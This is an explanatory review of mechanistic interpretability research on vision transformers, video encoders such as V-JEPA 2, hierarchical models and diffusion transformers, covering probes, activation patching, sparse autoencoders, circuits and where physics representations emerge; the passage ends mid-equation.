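# Mechanistic interpretability of video, hierarchical and diffusion transformers

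## What are these models, and what does it mean to study their mechanisms?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Researchers do this by examining and changing the network's internal parts. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Researchers can inspect the network's weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, and its activations, which are the numbers it computes for a particular input, but the hard part is working out what these numbers mean.

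Most mechanistic interpretability research concerns language models. Work on vision has mainly studied plain vision transformers that classify images, and CLIP, a model that maps images and text into one shared space. Other vision transformers include video encoders, which turn a clip into representations that other programs can use; hierarchical models such as Swin, which process an image at several scales; and diffusion transformers, which generate images and video. All of these descend from the plain vision transformer, so we start there.

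### The plain vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT. The smallest version in the paper, ViT-Base, has 86 million weights in 12 successive blocks. It cuts a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 224²/16² = 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, since every pixel has three colour values. A learned matrix turns these numbers into a vector called the patch's token, which in ViT-Base also happens to have 768 entries. The model then adds to each token a learned vector that depends only on the patch's position, because attention by itself takes no account of order. One extra token, the class token, corresponds to no patch and brings the total to 197. It starts out the same for every image, and the model uses its final value to predict the label.

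Each block consists of an attention layer and an MLP. Tokens exchange information only in the attention layers, through units known as attention heads, of which ViT-Base has 12 per block. For every token a head computes a query and a key, two short vectors. The better the query of token $i$ matches the key of token $j$, the larger the attention weight $A_{ij}$, and the weights for each token $i$ add up to one. The head's output for token $i$ is

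$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j ,$$

where $x_j$ is the current content of token $j$, after a rescaling step (layer normalization), and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices. Elhage and colleagues stressed that this formula keeps two matters apart. The queries and keys (the QK part) determine which tokens the head reads from, while the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ (the output-value or OV part) determine what it copies from them. The MLP, by contrast, transforms each token on its own. In ViT-Base it expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a non-linear function and contracts the result to 768 again.

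Neither layer overwrites a token. Each adds its output to what is already there, and the running total is the residual stream. If $z_i^{(0)}$ is the vector with which token $i$ enters the first block, then after $L$ blocks with $H$ heads each the token is

$$z_i^{(L)} = z_i^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{a=1}^{H} h_i^{(\ell,a)} + m_i^{(\ell)}\Big),$$

where $h_i^{(\ell,a)}$ is the output of head $a$ in block $\ell$ and $m_i^{(\ell)}$ is the output of that block's MLP. For ViT-Base, leaving constant terms aside, this is a sum of 157 vectors: the starting vector, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and what one layer writes into it stays available to all later layers unless some layer cancels it.

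After the last block, the model normalizes the class token and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each possible label. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this gives 1,000 scores, called logits. The label with the highest score is the model's prediction.

Several features of this design make it easier to interpret. The number of tokens is fixed, and each token corresponds to the same image position throughout the network. Any token can attend to any other in every block. The computation takes one forward pass and ends in a named label.

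### Video encoders

The simplest way to feed video to a transformer is to take some frames, cut each into patches as above and input all the patches together. *ViViT* (Arnab, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) compared this with tubelets, small blocks of video that extend over a few frames. A tubelet of 2 × 16 × 16 covers the same 16-by-16 square in two successive frames and becomes a single token, so 16 frames of 224 by 224 pixels yield 8 × 14 × 14 = 1,568 tokens. The choice matters for interpretation because tubelets let the first matrix mix neighbouring frames, so a token can carry information about motion before any attention head has run. When frames are cut up separately, all comparison across time happens inside the transformer.

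The number of tokens grows with the length of the clip, and the computation needed for attention grows with the square of that number. Designers have therefore tried several forms of space-time attention. In joint attention, every token can attend to every other token in any frame. *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021) proposed divided attention, in which each block lets a patch attend first to the patches at the same position in other frames and then to the patches in its own frame. With 8 frames of 196 patches each, joint attention requires 1,569 comparisons per patch and divided attention requires 206. Arnab and colleagues tested other variants. In one, a transformer processes each frame (or each time slice of tubelets) separately and a second transformer combines the results. In another, half of the heads in each block attend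 over space and the other half over time. The architecture of a divided model fixes which heads can move information between frames, whereas any head in a joint model might do so, and researchers can only find out which ones do by examining the trained network.

Video encoders also differ in what they learn from. ViViT and TimeSformer learn from clips labelled with the name of an action, and training raises the logit of the correct name. Predicting these labels does not always require a model to keep track of time. When Bertasius and colleagues removed attention between frames from TimeSformer, its accuracy on Kinetics-400, a dataset of human action clips, was 76.9%, compared with 77.4% with joint attention. On Something-Something v2, whose classes depend on motion, accuracy was 36.6% without attention between frames and 58.5% with joint attention.

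*VideoMAE* (Tong, Song et al., 2022) trains an encoder on video without labels. It hides 90 to 95% of a clip's tokens, gives the encoder the rest, and trains a second, smaller network (the decoder) to fill in the missing pixels from the encoder's output. The loss is the average squared difference between the true and reconstructed pixel values over the hidden tokens. Successive frames look much alike, so if the hidden positions changed from frame to frame, the decoder could often copy a hidden patch from the frame before or after. VideoMAE therefore hides the same positions in every frame, which prevents this copying wherever nothing moves.

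V-JEPA 2, a model from Meta, also learns by filling gaps, but Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, have it predict representations instead of pixels. Write $y$ for the full clip and $x$ for the clip with parts removed. The encoder $E_\theta$ processes $x$, and a second network, the predictor $P_\phi$, receives the result together with markers $\Delta_y$ for the missing positions. Training minimizes

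$$\big\| P_\phi(\Delta_y, E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}\big(E_{\bar\theta}(y)\big) \big\|_1$$

over the missing parts. The target comes from $E_{\bar\theta}$, a copy of the encoder whose weights are a slowly moving average of the encoder's own, and "sg" (stop-gradient) means that training does not adjust the target to make it easier to predict. Without these two precautions the encoder could reduce the loss to zero by giving every clip the same representation. The argument for the design is that a model which must predict pixels spends effort on details that nobody could predict, such as the exact place of every leaf on a tree, while a model that predicts representations can leave them out.

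V-JEPA 2 therefore gives an interpreter no named output. It returns a vector for each tubelet, and the interpreter has to investigate what those vectors encode about the clip. There are also many of them. At the largest setting Assran and colleagues used, 64 frames of 384 by 384 pixels, a clip becomes 18,432 tokens, and a single head computes about 340 million attention weights, compared with fewer than 39,000 for the photograph in ViT-Base.

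### Hierarchical transformers

*Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin et al., 2021) introduced a vision transformer for object detection and segmentation as well as image classification. Detection and segmentation need fine detail, so Swin starts from patches of only 4 by 4 pixels, which gives 3,136 tokens for a 224-by-224 image. To limit computation, each token attends only to tokens in its own 7-by-7 window, and the windows shift from one block to the next so that information can cross their borders. Between stages, the model merges each group of four neighbouring tokens into one wider token. In Swin-T, the smallest version, the image goes from 3,136 tokens of width 96 in the first stage to 49 tokens of width 768 in the last. The windows prevent a head in an early stage from attending to the far side of the image, whatever it has learned. The residual stream is a running sum only within a stage,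 because each merge applies a new matrix to it and changes both the number of tokens and their vector space.

### Diffusion transformers

A diffusion transformer generates images, whereas the other models take them as input. During training, a program mixes real images with varying amounts of random noise, from almost none to almost all, and the network learns to predict the noise from the mixture. Generation starts from pure noise. In each denoising step, the network predicts the noise in its input, and the program removes part of the predicted noise and passes the result to the next step. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) presented DiT, the model that gave the family its name, and used 250 steps per image when measuring quality. Many later models use a variant called rectified flow, which connects image and noise by a straight line. The network predicts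 the direction of travel along that line, which in principle allows fewer steps. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the paper on Stable Diffusion 3, scaled up this method.

DiT's tokens are patches of a compressed image, called the latent, rather than patches of pixels. A separate network compresses an image of 256 × 256 × 3 numbers into a latent of 32 × 32 × 4, and another network turns the finished latent back into pixels. According to the survey *Generative Models* (2026), nearly all large image and video generators now work this way. DiT's blocks resemble those of a ViT, but its inputs and output differ. After the last block, a linear layer converts each token into its own patch of predicted noise, so the output has the same shape as the input and no single token summarizes the image. DiT also takes in the noise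 level and a class label that specifies what to depict. Both enter through adaptive layer normalization (AdaLN), which rescales the activations in every block.

Earlier text-to-image transformers mostly used cross-attention, in which image tokens read from a fixed encoding of the prompt. *TIDE* (2026) notes that most leading models now use MM-DiT, the design of Stable Diffusion 3. In MM-DiT, text and image tokens have separate weights but join in one sequence for attention, so the text representation changes along with the image. Video diffusion transformers extend this scheme to latents that cover many frames.

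The main complication in studying these models is that they run many times to make one picture. The largest DiT has 448 heads, 16 in each of its 28 blocks, and over 250 steps they run 112,000 times in total. A head may do one thing when the input is nearly all noise and another when the picture is nearly finished, so a claim about the head's function has to specify the step.

### Methods that read activations

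Some interpretability methods only record what happens in a network, while others alter it. An imaginary video classifier with two labels, "ball rolls left" and "ball rolls right", can illustrate both.

A probe is a small model that learns to predict some property of the input from the network's activations. Its usual form, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives it, is

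$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, $W$ and $b$ are the probe's own weights and $g$ converts the result into a prediction. In the imaginary case one would record the activations of block 6 for several thousand clips, train a probe to tell left from right, and test it on new clips. A linear probe like this one can succeed only if the property lies in the activations in a simple form. A larger probe can do more of the work itself. The one with which Assran and colleagues evaluate V-JEPA 2 has four layers and its own attention, which suits their purpose of measuring how useful the representations are, but its success says less about the form in which the encoder holds the information.

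Attention maps, which are simpler still, plot the weights $A_{ij}$ over the image. A map might show that a head, at the token covering the ball, reads mostly from where the ball was a moment earlier. It would not show what the head copies from there, which depends on the OV part.

Direct attribution uses the residual sum to split each logit into one term for every head and MLP. This works because the final class token is a sum of component outputs and the last matrix is linear; a course page from the Bau Lab, an interpretability group, derives the split by moving the matrix inside the sum. The final normalization complicates this because it divides the whole sum by a number that depends on all its terms, so that number is usually held at its value from the actual run. For a clip of the ball, the method might give head 3 of block 11 a contribution of +2.1 to the logit for "rolls left". It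 counts only what a component adds directly to the output, so a head in block 2 whose output matters because a later MLP uses it will score close to zero.

Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, address a different problem. A network can represent more properties than it has neurons, so that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE rewrites an activation vector $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_k f_k(x)\, d_k ,$$

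where the directions $d_k$ form a large learned dictionary and training keeps most of the strengths $f_k(x)$ at zero for any given input. Each direction is a feature. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, a software toolkit for vision models, provide SAEs that expand 768 dimensions into 49,152 features. To learn what a feature stands for, one looks at the inputs that activate it most, and in the imaginary classifier one feature might turn out to be active only on tokens that cover something moving left. The name is then a human judgement about a set of examples, and it may be wrong.

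### Methods that change activations

Ablation means removing a component's output and checking how the model's behavior changes. One can set the output to zero, but the rest of the network may never receive that value in normal use. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider it slightly more principled to substitute the component's average output over many inputs. If the imaginary classifier can no longer tell left from right when the average replaces head 3's output, its answer depended on that head.

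Activation patching is more precise, since it replaces an activation with one from another run of the same network. The experimenter picks two inputs that differ in a single respect, such as a clip of the ball and the same frames in reverse order. They run the network on the first clip and save its activations, then run it on the second clip and insert a saved activation at one chosen place. If the answer flips from "right" to "left", the activation at that place carries the direction of motion in a form that the rest of the network uses. Repeating this for every block, head or token shows where the information travels. A finer version, path patching, lets the inserted activation reach only one later component, which shows whether two components interact directly.

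Copying activations from a normal run into an altered one tests whether they are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether they are necessary to maintain it. The literature calls the first test "denoising", though it is unrelated to diffusion. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give very different results. If an effect requires two heads, restoring only one does not bring it back, but disrupting either one removes it. If either head is enough on its own, disrupting only one changes nothing, so neither appears to contribute.

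Researchers can also delete a feature from the residual stream, or add more of its direction and watch how the output changes, which is called steering. A transcoder uses sparse features to describe computation rather than representations. It stands in for an MLP, predicting the MLP's output from its input using a few active features. In the classifier, a transcoder might show that an MLP produces "moving left" when the features "ball here now" and "ball further right before" are both active.

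Such steps connect to form a circuit, a small set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. In the imaginary task, a head that finds the ball's earlier position and an MLP that turns the displacement into a direction would form a circuit. Researchers can test a proposed circuit by disrupting everything outside it and checking that the model still answers correctly. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that this shows the circuit is sufficient, but rarely that it is the smallest one possible.

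### Information present and information used

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* observes that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. Attention maps and SAE features have the same limitation. Another weakness is that a probe can use any difference that separates the training examples. This is one of several problems that have led to a critical literature on probing, which Belinkov reviewed in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). In *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, Chereddy (2026) trained probes to distinguish a bowling clip that ends in a strike from one that ends in the gutter. The probes reached 100% accuracy from the first layer, which is too early for the network to have computed the outcome. They could do this because there was only one pair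 of videos, so any visual difference was enough to tell them apart.

Probing tests whether information is present in a model's activations, patching tests whether those activations affect its output, and the two can disagree in either direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined ViTs that count objects. In the final layer, probes could decode the count from the tokens covering the objects, but patching those tokens did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, patching the same tokens changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. Patching alone could not establish whether the middle-layer tokens carried the count itself or an intermediate signal used to compute it.

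Interventions therefore give stronger evidence than probes about what a network uses, but a negative result can mislead. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied a small network trained on strings of brackets, from which a probe could recover how deeply the brackets were nested. Deleting the directions that encoded depth from the residual stream did not change accuracy on the harder versions of the task, but interventions on queries and keys showed that the same directions helped determine where attention went. The deletion result alone would have wrongly suggested that the network ignored depth.

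Backup components can mislead in a similar way. In some language models, when an experimenter removes one head, others that normally contribute little take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which these heads made up for about 70% of the loss, so an important head looked minor. A diffusion transformer can also repair damage across denoising steps, because each step takes the previous step's result as its input. Damage from an ablation at step 20 may be gone by step 250, because the intact network has had 230 steps to correct it.

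## How much is known about them compared with ViT classifiers and CLIP?

Researchers have applied all the main methods described above to plain ViT classifiers or to CLIP. Their results are the standard for judging work on other transformers, although even ViT classifiers and CLIP are far from fully explained.

### CLIP's heads described in words

CLIP has a text encoder and an image encoder, which is a ViT in most of these studies. Training moves each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing its vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a zebra" and picking the closest.

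Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt applied the same comparison to parts of the image encoder in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2024). As in direct attribution, they split the encoder's output into one term for each head and MLP, then split each head's term by source token. Summing the terms from one token over all heads and layers gives that token's contribution, which one can plot over the image.

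Every term lies in the space that images and texts share, so one can compare it with text. For each head, an algorithm called TextSpan picks from a list of descriptions the ones whose directions capture the most variation in the head's output across images. Some heads responded mainly to shape, others to colour or texture. Gandelsman and colleagues also used the descriptions to choose which heads to ablate.

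Like direct attribution in general, this method misses heads that act through later layers. The descriptions can also make heads look more specialised than they are. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) studied a wider set of models in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* and found that a component often encoded several image properties, and that several components often encoded the same property.

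### Features in every layer

An SAE can separate properties that share a head or a neuron. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2 (a ViT trained on images without labels). They described 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all. They and 16 people from outside the field also rated features and single neurons without knowing which was which. Both groups found the features easier to interpret than the neurons at every layer.

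Many early features depend on the patch grid. One responds to an L-shaped corner, but not if the corner is split between patches. Others respond to curves at a particular angle or to a particular row or column of the image. By layer 5, one feature responds to the foreheads of various animals. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, with features such as one for the narrow space between two objects.

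To link features across layers, Kim and colleagues built what they call a residual replacement model. It is a graph whose nodes are features and whose edges join features in adjacent layers. They estimate the importance of the edge from feature $u$ to feature $d$ as

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u'),$$

where $m$ is the logit of the class in question minus the average logit, and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over the dataset. An edge therefore scores highly if $u$ is far from its usual value, $d$ reacts strongly to $u$, and the logit reacts strongly to $d$. The search for a circuit begins in the last layer, where it keeps the $k$ features that matter most for the class. It then keeps the $k$ features in the layer before that matter most for those, and so on back to the first layer.

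For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit begins with features for the colour green. Features for round shapes appear in layer 6, features for round fruit in layer 8, and a feature that responds only to Granny Smiths in layer 9.

The test of such a circuit $C$ is its faithfulness, the share of the full model's result that it preserves:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

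Here $G$ is the full graph and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, faithfulness was 94.1% for the supervised ViT, 85.1% for DINOv2 and 82.3% for CLIP. Circuits of randomly chosen features reached about 30%. Kim and colleagues also tested the links between features by ablating a circuit's chosen features in one layer and measuring how much its chosen features in later layers weakened. In the supervised ViT, the average drop was 54.5%, compared with 35.6% for random circuits. The evidence for the choice of features is therefore stronger than the evidence for the links between them.

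The circuits were still good enough to correct a fault. The classifier's feature for "freight car" drew partly on a feature for graffiti, which often covers freight cars in ImageNet. Kim and colleagues removed such misleading features for seven classes. This raised the model's score for telling real examples from images that contained only the misleading cue from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, and barely changed its overall accuracy.

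The graph has two large omissions. It averages each feature over all tokens, so it does not show where in the image a feature is active. It also connects one layer's features to the next layer's without showing what the attention heads and MLPs do in between, a limitation that Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

Transcoders partly fill the second gap because they describe what an MLP computes. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders on CLIP and DINO, then traced how the models recognize abstract concepts in icons, such as "angry" in a picture of a face and flames. Features for colours and simple shapes dominated the early layers, and features for objects came before the abstract concept. Icons with written words were processed through a different pathway. Interventions confirmed that the intermediate features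 affected the result. The names given to these features are less certain because they rest on correlations with labels that a language model gave to the icons. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) studies cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature found at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of several later layers.

### Circuits made of connections

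In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) searched for the connections that a ViT needs to recognize a given class. A connection runs from the output of one head or MLP, through the residual stream, to the input of a later component. Their method, Vi-CD, adapts an automatic search that others developed for language models. To keep the search manageable, Vi-CD treats all heads in a block as sharing one input, which leaves about 2,000 candidate connections in ViT-Base.

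Activation patching needs a second input that lacks the information in question. In a sentence one can swap a single word, but an object in a photograph covers many patches, and blacking them out would produce an image unlike any the model was trained on. Żukowska and colleagues therefore used a dataset in which one program cuts out the object and an inpainting model fills the hole with plausible background, so that a zebra on a plain, for example, becomes an empty plain.

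Vi-CD runs the model on both images and goes through the connections one at a time, replacing what each carries for the original image with what it carries for the inpainted one. If the logit of the correct class hardly changes, the connection is not part of the circuit. The input to component $v$ is then

$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_{u} \big( i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x}) \big),$$

where $r_u(x)$ is the output of component $u$ for the original image, $r_u(\tilde{x})$ is its output for the inpainted one, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 for connections in the circuit and 0 for all others.

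In ViT-Base, Vi-CD found circuits that kept almost perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the connections. These were about ten times smaller than equally accurate circuits from EAP-IG, a faster method that uses gradients to estimate the importance of connections. Vi-CD also found small, accurate circuits in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

That accuracy was measured only on images of the target class, so a circuit that answered "zebra" to everything would also score 100%. Żukowska and colleagues also merged the circuits of two classes, and the result could tell the classes apart without further training, which makes it less likely that the circuits give the same answer to every image. The corrupted image has the same background as the original, so the circuits leave out any use the model makes of the background to recognize the object.

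The search also finds different circuits for the same class from run to run. Żukowska and colleagues repeated it 20 times per class, with a different sample of 128 images each time. Any two circuits for the same class shared 60 to 80% of their combined connections. Connections that start from attention heads were the least stable. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy in the model, in which several overlapping circuits can do the same job.

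Stronger evidence comes from using the circuits to change behaviour. If someone writes the name of another object on a picture, CLIP often labels the picture with the written word. Żukowska and colleagues located the connections responsible for this effect and removed the direction associated with the text from the outputs that feed them. For large lettering, this reduced the attack's success rate from 39.1% to 2.8% and accuracy on clean images from 57.0% to 55.8%. Defending against text along the border reduced clean accuracy more, from 57.1% to 49.9%. Steering the same number of random connections suppressed the attack much less.

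The random control had more effect in another test, which added words for weapons to captions. Steering the circuits cut the rate at which CLIP matched harmless images to these captions from 11.7% to about 5%. Steering random connections cut it to about 9%, so part of the improvement did not depend on finding the right circuit.

### Tools and surveys

Experiments like these need software that can save and replace a model's activations. In April 2025, the Prisma toolkit by Joseph and colleagues supported more than 75 models and included more than 80 sets of trained SAE weights. Among the supported models, they name only two video encoders, ViViT and V-JEPA (the predecessor of V-JEPA 2), and no hierarchical models or diffusion transformers. They mention SAEs for video transformers in their conclusion, but all the SAEs and transcoders they list as released are for CLIP or DINO.

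The released SAEs also show that CLIP is harder to describe than a small language model. SAEs for GPT-2 Small typically use 12 to 74 features per token, but Joseph and colleagues needed more than 500 per patch for a comparable reconstruction in CLIP. They leave open whether images contain more information per token or whether training methods borrowed from language models work poorly for vision.

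General surveys have a similar focus. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, February 2025) covers CLIP and its relatives, language models that take images as input, and text-to-image diffusion models. It has no separate category for video encoders or hierarchical transformers. Much of the diffusion research it discusses concerns U-Nets, the convolutional networks that earlier image generators used. The survey lists the attention between text and image in diffusion transformers as an open research area, and the decomposition of text-to-video models as a gap. It also describes finding circuits for particular tasks as an open problem for all the multimodal models it covers. Vi-CD has since found such circuits in CLIP.

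Later assessments of how well diffusion models are understood are hardly more favourable. In June 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models* described the field as being in its early stages, with some research on attention patterns in diffusion transformers but no systematic way to find circuits. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* said that mechanistic understanding of diffusion models, including those that generate text, "remains lacking".

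### Method by method

The table gives a published example for each method and kind of model. "None found" means that a search found no published study. A dash means that a study may or may not exist.

| Method | ViT classifiers and CLIP | Video encoders | Hierarchical models | Diffusion transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* | Chereddy | – | – |
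| Ablation of heads or layers | Gandelsman and colleagues | Chereddy | Balasubramanian and colleagues (whole layers) | – |
| Activation patching | *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* | Chereddy | None found | – |
| SAEs | Kim and colleagues | Joseph and colleagues (software only) | None found | El Harzli and colleagues |
| Transcoders | Ding and colleagues | Joseph and colleagues (software only) | – | – |
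| Full circuits | Żukowska and colleagues | – | – | – |

The entry for SAEs on diffusion transformers refers to *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026), in which El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues edited images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 by changing individual features without changing the prompt. The only example among hierarchical models is the study by Balasubramanian and colleagues, who extended the decomposition of CLIP to Swin and MaxViT, which both work in stages.

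## Where do motion and physics appear inside a video encoder?

Chereddy's bowling clips showed that a probe on video can easily succeed for the wrong reason. Other researchers have used more videos and stricter controls to try to find the layers at which a video encoder represents moving objects, their speed and direction, and whether an event is physically possible.

### Concepts that extend over time

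*Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (Kowal, Dave et al., 2024) introduced the first method for finding concepts in video transformers without labels. A concept is a group of space-time regions that the model represents in a similar way. Earlier methods for images cut up the picture and clustered the pieces, but there are far more ways to cut up a video, so Kowal and colleagues cut up the activations instead. For every attention head in every layer, they took the keys of all tokens in a video and grouped neighbouring tokens with similar keys into about 12 connected regions. Such a region can follow an object from frame to frame. They then averaged the keys within each region and clustered the averages across 30 videos. Each cluster is a concept, and a person who looks at its regions can describe what they have in common.

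The obvious way to rank concepts is to mask them one at a time and measure how much worse the model does. In a transformer this has little effect because of backup components. Kowal and colleagues therefore masked a large random set of concepts at once, across all layers and heads, and repeated this at least 4,000 times per model. The importance of concept $c_i$ is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k\,:\,c_i \in C^k} \big( D(\tilde{y}) - D(\hat{y}_k) \big),$$

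where $C^k$ is the set masked in trial $k$ of $K$, $D$ measures performance, $\tilde{y}$ is the normal prediction and $\hat{y}_k$ is the prediction under the mask. A concept scores highly if the model tends to do badly in the trials that mask it. When Kowal and colleagues removed concepts in this order, the performance of a VideoMAE action classifier fell much faster than when they removed them at random or ranked them by single masks. The same scores can rank whole attention heads.

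They compared four models: TCOW, which tracks an object even while something hides it; VideoMAE trained to name actions; VideoMAE trained without labels; and InternVideo, which learns to match videos with text. To match concepts, they ran the models on the same videos and measured the overlap between the concepts' regions, defined as the volume common to all the regions divided by the total volume they cover. They found 40 sets of four matching concepts, one from each model, with an average overlap of 17.1%, compared with 0.6% for all possible sets. The average had to be high because the search kept only overlaps above 15%, so the main finding is that models trained so differently have matching concepts at all.

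In the early layers, concepts mostly marked fixed regions of the space-time volume, regardless of what was in them. In the middle layers, all four models had concepts that followed individual objects, and all except TCOW, which was trained on synthetic scenes, had concepts that followed hands. Concepts in the deep layers concerned events. Three of the models, including the VideoMAE trained without labels, picked out a container before an object fell into it.

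The method has a setting that must be tuned for each model, and it works poorly on concepts spread over the frame. A region that follows a ball shows only that the ball's tokens have similar keys at successive moments. The keys could be similar because the ball looks the same throughout, so these concepts do not show that a model represents the ball's motion.

### Tests of prediction

The predictor in V-JEPA models can forecast the rest of a clip, which allows a different kind of test. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method from research on infants. They showed the first V-JEPA pairs of nearly identical videos, one of which breaks a law of physics, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. The model predicts the representations of upcoming frames from the frames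 so far, and the distance between the predicted and actual representations is used as a measure of surprise. The model passes if this distance is larger for the impossible video.

V-JEPA judged 98% of pairs correctly in the IntPhys benchmark, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel, where guessing would give 50%. VideoMAE-v2, which predicts pixels, and two multimodal language models scored little better than untrained networks. V-JEPA was good at object permanence, but no better than untrained networks at collisions or solidity. Garrido and colleagues chose the context length that worked best for each model and property, so these are best-case scores.

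Prediction error can also be high for reasons unrelated to physics. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) used rendered videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a hole. In each setting, the ball sometimes stopped at platform height and sometimes kept falling. The largest V-JEPA 2 model had a higher average error when the ball stopped, even over the platform, where stopping is correct and falling through is impossible. The error depended on the ball's path, not on whether that path was physically possible. Using a fixed error threshold to classify videos as impossible gave a balanced accuracy of 53.9%.

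### The Physics Emergence Zone

Behavioural tests do not show where in the network information about physics arises. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked for it in the encoders of V-JEPA 2 (Large, Huge and Giant) and VideoMAE-v2. They used possible and impossible videos from IntPhys. In the impossible ones, an object appears or vanishes, a cube turns into a cone, or a trajectory reverses. Each impossible video has a possible counterpart that differs only at a single "breakpoint" frame, so colour, texture and scenery should not help to tell the two apart. At every layer, Joseph and colleagues averaged the residual stream over all tokens and trained a linear probe to distinguish possible videos from impossible ones.

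In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, the probe's accuracy was close to chance (50%) in the early layers, then rose sharply to between 85 and 95% about a third of the way through the network. Joseph and colleagues call this stretch the Physics Emergence Zone. In V-JEPA 2 Large, which has 24 layers, it lies around layer 8. The rise came at the same relative depth for all three kinds of violation. The Giant version of VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar jump, but the smaller versions did not show it reliably. Joseph and colleagues suggest that differences in capacity, training data or training objective may explain this.

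Accuracy was highest in the middle third of the network and declined towards the output. To check this with another method, Joseph and colleagues trained a new predictor on the representations from each layer of V-JEPA 2 Large and repeated the surprise test. The middle layers again gave the best results. The researchers suggest that the last layers serve the training objective and need not preserve details about individual objects.

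To test whether the jump at this depth occurs regardless of task, Joseph and colleagues trained probes to count objects, classify ImageNet photographs and name the actions in Something-Something v2. None of these tasks showed the jump. The jump did appear when probes distinguished shuffled videos from unshuffled ones, which also requires information about the order of events across the clip.

Other studies support the rise more clearly than the decline. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) probed V-JEPA 2 at four depths with a small non-linear probe in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*. On IntPhys2, a successor to IntPhys, they counted a scene as correct only if both possible clips received higher plausibility scores than both impossible ones. The probe got 16% of scenes right at a quarter of the depth, about the one in six expected from random scores, and 54% at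 three quarters. On a second benchmark, Minimal Video Pairs, it got both videos right in 51.6% of pairs at a quarter of the depth and 86.3% at the final layer, so there was no late decline. Four depths are too few to show whether the rise is sudden.

The high accuracy of linear probes may also be partly specific to IntPhys. On IntPhys2, Hristov and colleagues' linear probes reached only 57.9% with V-JEPA 2 Giant and 49.2%, which is chance, with VideoMAE-v2 Giant. However, Punzo and colleagues found a linear signal in VideoMAE-v2 on the same benchmark, with 51% of scenes right, so the result seems to depend on the probe's training and the choice of layer.

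*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) found no jump in probe accuracy on IntPhys across the layers of a small, 12-layer VideoMAE. Accuracy was 69.8% at the first layer, peaked at 70.1% at layer 5 and was mostly lower afterwards. A score near 70% after one layer suggests that a probe can solve part of IntPhys from simple cues, at least in this encoder. Adding the probe's own direction to the activations could flip its prediction at layers 0 to 5 but not at later layers, which Alam took as evidence that the physics representation is located in layers 0 to 5. But the probe read layer 5, so changes to later layers could not affect its prediction.

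### Speed before direction

To find out which physical quantities become readable in the zone, Joseph and colleagues generated videos of a single ball rolling in a straight line, seen from above. One set has 392 videos, which combine 8 directions, 7 constant speeds and 7 starting positions. In another set, of 280 videos, the ball starts at rest and accelerates at one of 5 rates. A ball's velocity can be written as

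$$(v_x, v_y) = (r\cos\theta,\; r\sin\theta),$$

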